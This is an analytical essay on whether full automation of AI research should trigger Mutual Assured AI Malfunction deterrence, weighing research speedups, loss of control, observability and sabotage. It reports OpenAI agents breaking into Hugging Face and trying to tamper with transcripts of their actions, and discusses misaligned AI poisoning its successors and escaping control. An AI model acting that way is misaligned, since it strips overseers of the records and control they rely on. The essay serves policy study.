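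A sharp dividing line is most likely where a laboratory keeps a mandatory human step while its AI gets much faster, and then removes it. The size of the jump in speed depends on how long the human step takes relative to the rest of the work. Removing a ten-day approval would make research about 3 times as fast if AI did the rest 20 times as fast as today, and about 100 times as fast if AI did the rest 1,000 times as fast. A laboratory that removed many small waits one at a time would speed up more gradually. The most abrupt change could therefore come from a quick decision by a few managers, with no new model or change in staff for outsiders to notice.

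## Does the distinction justify making full automation a trigger for deterrence?

If a laboratory can remove the last human step from its research unnoticed, a rival state might learn of it only after falling far behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another from going that far. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin by covertly spoiling training runs and later attack data centres openly. Supporters of the proposal predicted in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that such deterrence would become the norm once nations understood the stakes.

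MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. But MAIM relies on acting first, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. States therefore need some idea of which AI projects would justify an attack. Its proponents' main example of such a "red line" is intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research.

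### From full automation to sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made the argument in March 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja developed it that September. It has roughly five premises:

1. As long as people still do part of the research, the leading states stay within months of each other in AI.
2. A state that fully automated AI research could speed it up so much that a lead of months became a leap to superintelligence.
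3. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could overpower its rivals, possibly even those with nuclear weapons, and they couldn't rely on its promises not to.
4. AI systems that designed their successors with little human oversight might escape everyone's control, which would threaten the state's allies as well as its rivals.
5. Other states could detect such a project and disrupt it in time.

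Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that disruption would "clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were building the next generation of AI by themselves.

Setting the red line at full automation depends on the implicit first premise that only full automation could open up a decisive lead. If a partly automated laboratory could also open one up, states worried about speed would have to act earlier.

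The conclusion also requires sabotage to be less dangerous than letting the project continue. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

### What a six-month lead could become

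Wildeford and Delaney doubted the prospect of a decisive lead partly because they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on their article that even a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability if research sped up.

Arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose the leading state automates its research and goes ten times as fast, the speedup that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine, and its rival does the same six months later. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. If research went only twice as fast, the same six-month lead would amount to one year of progress, and if it went 20 times as fast, ten years.

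Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can therefore claim that a recursion could bring dominance without being explosive, because a single jump in speed could make a short lead much more valuable even if the pace then stayed the same.

If each advance also sped up the next, the gap would keep widening. In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling of software quality takes about three-quarters as long as the one before. A leader six months ahead would have software about 2.5 times as good as its rival's when it reached full automation. About 17 months later, its software would be nearly 40 times as good, even though the rival would have automated its own research six months after the leader. This calculation leaves out chip shortages, so it probably overstates how fast the gap would grow.

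The same arithmetic applies to any speedup, which is a problem for a red line at full automation. If a laboratory went five times as fast while people still made some of the decisions, its six-month lead would already be worth two and a half years of progress. If full automation then raised its pace to only 7.5 times the original, because it had too few chips to go faster, the lead would be worth three years and nine months. Full automation would have increased the danger, but most of the danger would have come earlier.

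The speed argument therefore supports a red line at full automation only if the last human steps slow research a great deal and chips don't. Since acceleration can begin at partial automation, a state that waited for full automation might act too late. If chips were the main limit, the state might attack a project that had gained little from removing people.

A lead in AI also has to become a lead in power. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China could steal the most advanced American models. But in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney notes that China might have too few chips to compete even with the same models. That would be especially likely if automated research depended heavily on experiments.

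Delaney also thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. States can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attack that disabled most of a country's missiles could still leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, expects AI to advance unevenly and many of its benefits to take years to appear because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods.

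Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the decisive advantage would be the ability to develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else. This is plausible for cyberweapons, which are software, but less certain for missile defences, which need factories and physical tests that automated AI research wouldn't directly speed up.

### The risk of losing control

A state might have reason to fear a rival's automated laboratory even if the laboratory made progress only slightly faster than before. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that during a recursion, AI systems would have broad freedom to design their successors with minimal human oversight. A flaw in one generation could then pass to the next unnoticed.

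Besides losing expertise, people who do less of the research have fewer opportunities to find problems, as Chan and colleagues point out. A misaligned AI system, one whose aims conflict with what people intended, could deliberately "poison" the development of its successors. Laboratories could use other AI systems to watch for this, but nobody yet knows how to make such monitoring reliable. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions, which are among the records an overseer would need.

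Higher speed would make all this worse by leaving less time to investigate each change, but the basic danger depends on whether people understand the work and can stop it, not on how fast it goes. The speed and control arguments can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same laboratory, as these imaginary cases show.

| Laboratory | Fully autonomous? | Danger of a decisive lead | Danger of losing control |
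|---|---|---|---|
| Research goes 10 times as fast, and people make the main decisions | No | High | Lower, if they understand the work |
| AI does everything unchecked, but a lack of chips keeps research to 1.5 times its old pace | Yes | Low | High |
| AI does everything 10 times as fast, but people review each generation before it builds the next | Unclear | High | Lower, if the review is thorough |
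| AI does everything 10 times as fast, unchecked | Yes | High | High |

Full automation is a better indicator of the danger of losing control than of the danger of a decisive lead. It is imperfect for both, because informed oversight can end before full automation or continue after it. A red line based on the danger of losing control would ideally depend on the quality of oversight, but a foreign state would find that even harder to judge than the extent of automation.

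Threats may also be less necessary here, because a state gains nothing by losing control of its own AI and so already has a reason to keep people involved. Wildeford and Delaney agree with Hendrycks and his co-authors that everyone could lose in this way, despite rejecting much of their case for MAIM. Threats would matter most if a state underestimated the risk, or knew about it and took it anyway to avoid losing the race.

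### Is the line too late?

David Abecassis argues that full automation is about the last point at which a rival could react. He does so in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He compares the problem to nuclear "breakout", in which a country quickly turns a permitted activity into a weapon. An AI system might soon go from writing software by itself, which is acceptable, to building a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

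Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. In Chan and colleagues' example, if removing people initially made research five times as fast, the pace would rise another tenfold in about three and a half months. That leaves some time to respond, but a government would have to notice the change, decide it was dangerous and carry out an attack. If research were going 20 times as fast, two months of hesitation would let the project make progress that would have taken more than three years at the old pace.

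Sabotage might also only delay the project. Abecassis points out that developers can return to the last saved version of a damaged model. The Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but this never halted AI development.

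Delays become less useful as the leader gets faster. If a laboratory works at twice its rival's pace, the rival can stop the gap from growing by keeping the laboratory idle half the time. At ten times the pace, the rival would have to keep it idle 90 per cent of the time. This gives a state worried about speed another reason to act before full automation.

Abecassis also expects "salami slicing", in which a state moves towards the forbidden point in steps too small to justify an attack. A laboratory might let AI choose a few more experiments each month, then approve its own code changes, then start small training runs. For this reason, Delaney calls accelerating progress through automated research a "quite fuzzy and continuous" red line. Even under a precise legal definition of full automation, a laboratory could keep one unimportant human task and claim that it was still complying.

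Abecassis would set the trigger much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Either would be easier to monitor than full automation, and would make more sense as a trigger if chips were the main limit on automated research. But it would also prevent many projects that had nothing to do with automating research. He accepts this because he wants deterrence to stop advanced AI from being developed at all, so his proposal doesn't rely on the distinction between partial and full automation.

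Hendrycks and Khoja leave open the possibility of drawing the line earlier. They think the inspections and other transparency measures they recommend could help states enforce limits with a wider margin of safety if recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence.

### What a rival could see

All these lines depend on what one state can find out about another's research. Hendrycks has said that thousands of AIs doing automated research would probably run for months, and that rivals could detect and disrupt them. Jason Ross Arnold doubts this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

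Arnold argues that states would focus too much on chips, computing power and data centres and miss advances in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American policymakers with R1, a model it had built with much less infrastructure than leading American models required. An intelligence agency that counted only chips would have had little warning of R1.

A state could also sabotage a rival's project because it mistook the project's purpose. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, China retaliates, and the conflict escalates. A state that feared such an attack might strike first. Arnold worries that each side could reason this way while knowing that the other was doing the same.

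Mazarr and two other RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had made a related criticism. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because it would be so hard to tell when a rival's AI had become dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that the race to superintelligence causes this problem whether or not states adopt MAIM. Governments would spy on one another and consider sabotage anyway. Under MAIM, they could at least discuss their red lines, agree on inspections and start with limited responses before considering drastic ones.

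This is a fair defence of talking to rivals, but it doesn't solve the problem with drawing the line at full automation. *Superintelligence Strategy* already asks states to tell dangerous projects apart from data centres that serve consumers. To tell a fully automated laboratory from a nearly automated one, they would also need to know whether people still made decisions inside it. Both laboratories might use the same kinds of buildings, chips and models. An inspector who counted the chips would learn how much research a laboratory could do, but not whether anyone had to approve it.

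Inspectors could ask to see records of approvals or interview the staff. Abecassis objects that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To get around this, he says, a state might have to threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in, which would be far more provocative.

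Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't defined how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still seem reluctant to test the threshold. Delaney similarly argues that Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still discourages it from sending more.

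In both of these examples, the event is usually visible. People notice a power cut or an aircraft over the border, even if nobody knows how the other side will respond, but full automation may be hidden. Not knowing how a rival will respond can make a state cautious, but if it can't tell whether the rival has already crossed the line, it may attack a project that hasn't.

### Giving a rival another option

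A narrow red line gives a rival a reason to comply. Rehman and his colleagues object that a state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to a threat or suffered the attack, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can tie their threats to especially risky methods, such as recursion. A rival could then choose a safer method, avoid an attack and keep the rest of its programme.

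A rule requiring a one-day approval would slow a laboratory only a little, even if AI did everything else in what used to be a 100-day cycle 20 times as fast as before. Laboratories could accept such a rule relatively easily, but a rival worried about speed would gain almost nothing from it. A ten-day approval would slow the race far more, but laboratories would be more tempted to skip it.

A rival worried about losing control might gain more, even from the one-day approval. If people used that day to investigate the new system and could reject it, they might catch a serious problem with little loss of speed.

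This makes it easier to defend negotiating over full automation than treating it as an automatic trigger for sabotage. States could agree to keep informed human review of each new generation of AI systems without first agreeing on how much full automation would speed up research. They would still need separate limits on pace or computing power if they feared that a rival would gain a decisive lead.

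### What governments could announce

Delaney has estimated how likely MAIM is to restrain AI development. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he puts the chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 per cent. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how MAIM could fail even if each step were more likely than not.

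Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants them to gather better intelligence on each other's progress, and to protect their societies and AI infrastructure well enough that a sudden attack would fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience and aims to avoid disrupting American technological progress. Neither approach needs a red line at full automation.

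Mazarr's recommendations conflict with MAIM in practice. He recommends hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily protected project would cause panic. Dispersing a project would make it harder to destroy but also harder to inspect, so his approach depends more heavily on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually. If a laboratory could suddenly work many times faster after removing a human step, its rivals would have less reason to be patient.

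Chan and colleagues don't settle this dispute. In September 2026 they recommended that countries consider clarifying "whether and how" they would deter others from scaling up automated AI research, possibly in cooperation with other states. They also recommended sharing information about incidents, agreeing to report early warning signs and running war games.

Their wording refers to scaling up automated research, so it could cover a large expansion that still left people with some of the work. This fits the evidence about speed better than a trigger that requires every task to be automated. It would also let governments consider how many AI researchers a project runs and how much computing power it uses, which would be easier to estimate than the number of decisions people still make.

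A government that followed this advice would still have to define automated research and say whether a project would count if AI did all the work but people had to approve each new generation. A laboratory that wanted to avoid sabotage would need to know this before changing how it worked.
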